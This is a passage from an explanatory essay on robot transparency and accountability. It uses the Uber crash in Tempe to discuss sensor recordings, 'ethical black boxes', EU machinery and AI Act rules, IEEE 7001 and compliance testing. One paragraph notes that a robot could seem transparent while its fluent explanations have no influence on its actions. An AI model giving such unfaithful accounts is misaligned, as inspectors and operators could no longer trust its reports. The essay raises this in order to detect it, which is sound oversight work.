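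Live diagrams have two drawbacks for a case like Tempe. First, they can change too fast for a person to follow. A robot's software may use the parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, and the labels on Mill Avenue changed several times in about one second. Second, a developer sees only how the robot handles the situations it meets. To find the Tempe problem this way, someone would have had to walk a bicycle across the test track, away from any crosswalk, and ask why the predicted path was wrong.

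Recordings let people examine events that happened too fast to follow at the time. Uber played back the car's sensor data for the investigators, who used it to build their timeline. They could compare the car's speed with data from Volvo's recorders, but they seem to have had no independent source for the software's object labels and predicted paths. The operator said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

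Recordings can mislead too. In the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. Anyone relying on the video alone would have concluded that the operator had almost no chance to react.

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Uber's car already kept such records because its engineers needed them for development. A home robot may keep none, in which case neither the user nor the manufacturer can establish afterwards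 why it failed to find the green mug.

For a robot that runs on a neural network, the recorder could save the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions, the exact version of the network and any random numbers it used. Investigators could then run the network again to recompute its internal activity, so the recorder needn't store it. They would still have to interpret that activity, which is difficult, and the recordings would contain video of people in their homes.

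### What the law requires

The most direct legal requirement is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, including many robots, but not cars. Under the health and safety requirements in its Annex III, machines with some autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, such as what the machine is going to do and why. Their control systems must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that national authorities can check that the machine complies.

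These rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The term "self-evolving" may not cover a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as many do.

The requirement to communicate doesn't favour any one method. A robot could project its path onto the floor to show what it is going to do, and explain why in a sentence. But the requirement covers what the robot plans rather than what it has perceived. A car in the same position as Uber's could have met it by announcing, accurately and clearly, that it was going to continue along the road.

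The EU's AI Act sets fuller duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems to keep logs, give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret their output, and enable the people overseeing them to understand their limits and stop them. These duties were due to cover safety-related AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from their direct scope to avoid overlap with the machinery rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

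Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague and doesn't brake. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI itself. The Tempe investigation depended on such records, which supports the concern. But the same law also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products to August 2028, so keeping machinery under the AI Act wouldn't by itself have protected the driver sooner. The greater risk is that the Commission's requirements arrive late or are weaker than the originals.

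Many mistakes will fall outside these duties. The amended AI Act counts AI as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience don't count. Software that stops a robot arm when a child comes near could qualify, but software that labels a green mug as blue would not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. This duty doesn't include telling them what a robot has detected.

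Uber faced much lighter rules in Arizona. The state required companies to confirm that they met its safety conditions only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber had operators in its cars, so it didn't have to. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing inattentive operators. It also recommended that the federal road safety agency require safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary, and evaluate them.

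### Whether anyone can test compliance

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, tries to make transparency measurable. It sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for groups including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A manual with examples of the robot's behaviour would meet a low level for users. At a higher level, the robot must explain what it has just done when a user asks, and at a level above that, what it would do in a situation the user describes. For investigators, the levels concern what the robot records. Separate scales make sense because Uber's car was fairly transparent to investigators, who had its full data, but almost opaque to its operator.

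An inspector can more easily check whether a robot can answer questions than whether its answers are true or helpful. A robot could appear to meet a high level even if its fluent explanations had no influence on its movements. To detect this, inspectors would need to change the stated reason and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too, as researchers have done with driving models.

Inspectors could also test whether a robot meets the "comprehensible" requirement in the machinery rules. They could borrow a method from situation-awareness research: pause the task, ask trained operators what the robot plans to do, and compare their answers with its actual plan. The law would need to set a pass mark, which would mean deciding whether eight correct answers out of ten is good enough for a machine that can crush a hand.

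Recording requirements are the easiest to test. An inspector could secretly introduce a fault, let the robot fail and give only the recording to an engineer from outside the company. If the engineer can't identify the fault, the recording lacks something investigators would need.

All these tests depend on the situations the inspectors choose. If every pedestrian in a test uses a crosswalk, a car with no provision for jaywalkers will pass, and its displays and records will look fine. Operators are a good source of situations the inspectors missed. Uber asked its operators to mark each takeover on a tablet as either critical or a sign of odd behaviour by the car. If any of them had taken over because of a jaywalker before March 2018, Uber's designers would have had a recording of the kind of scene their software couldn't handle.
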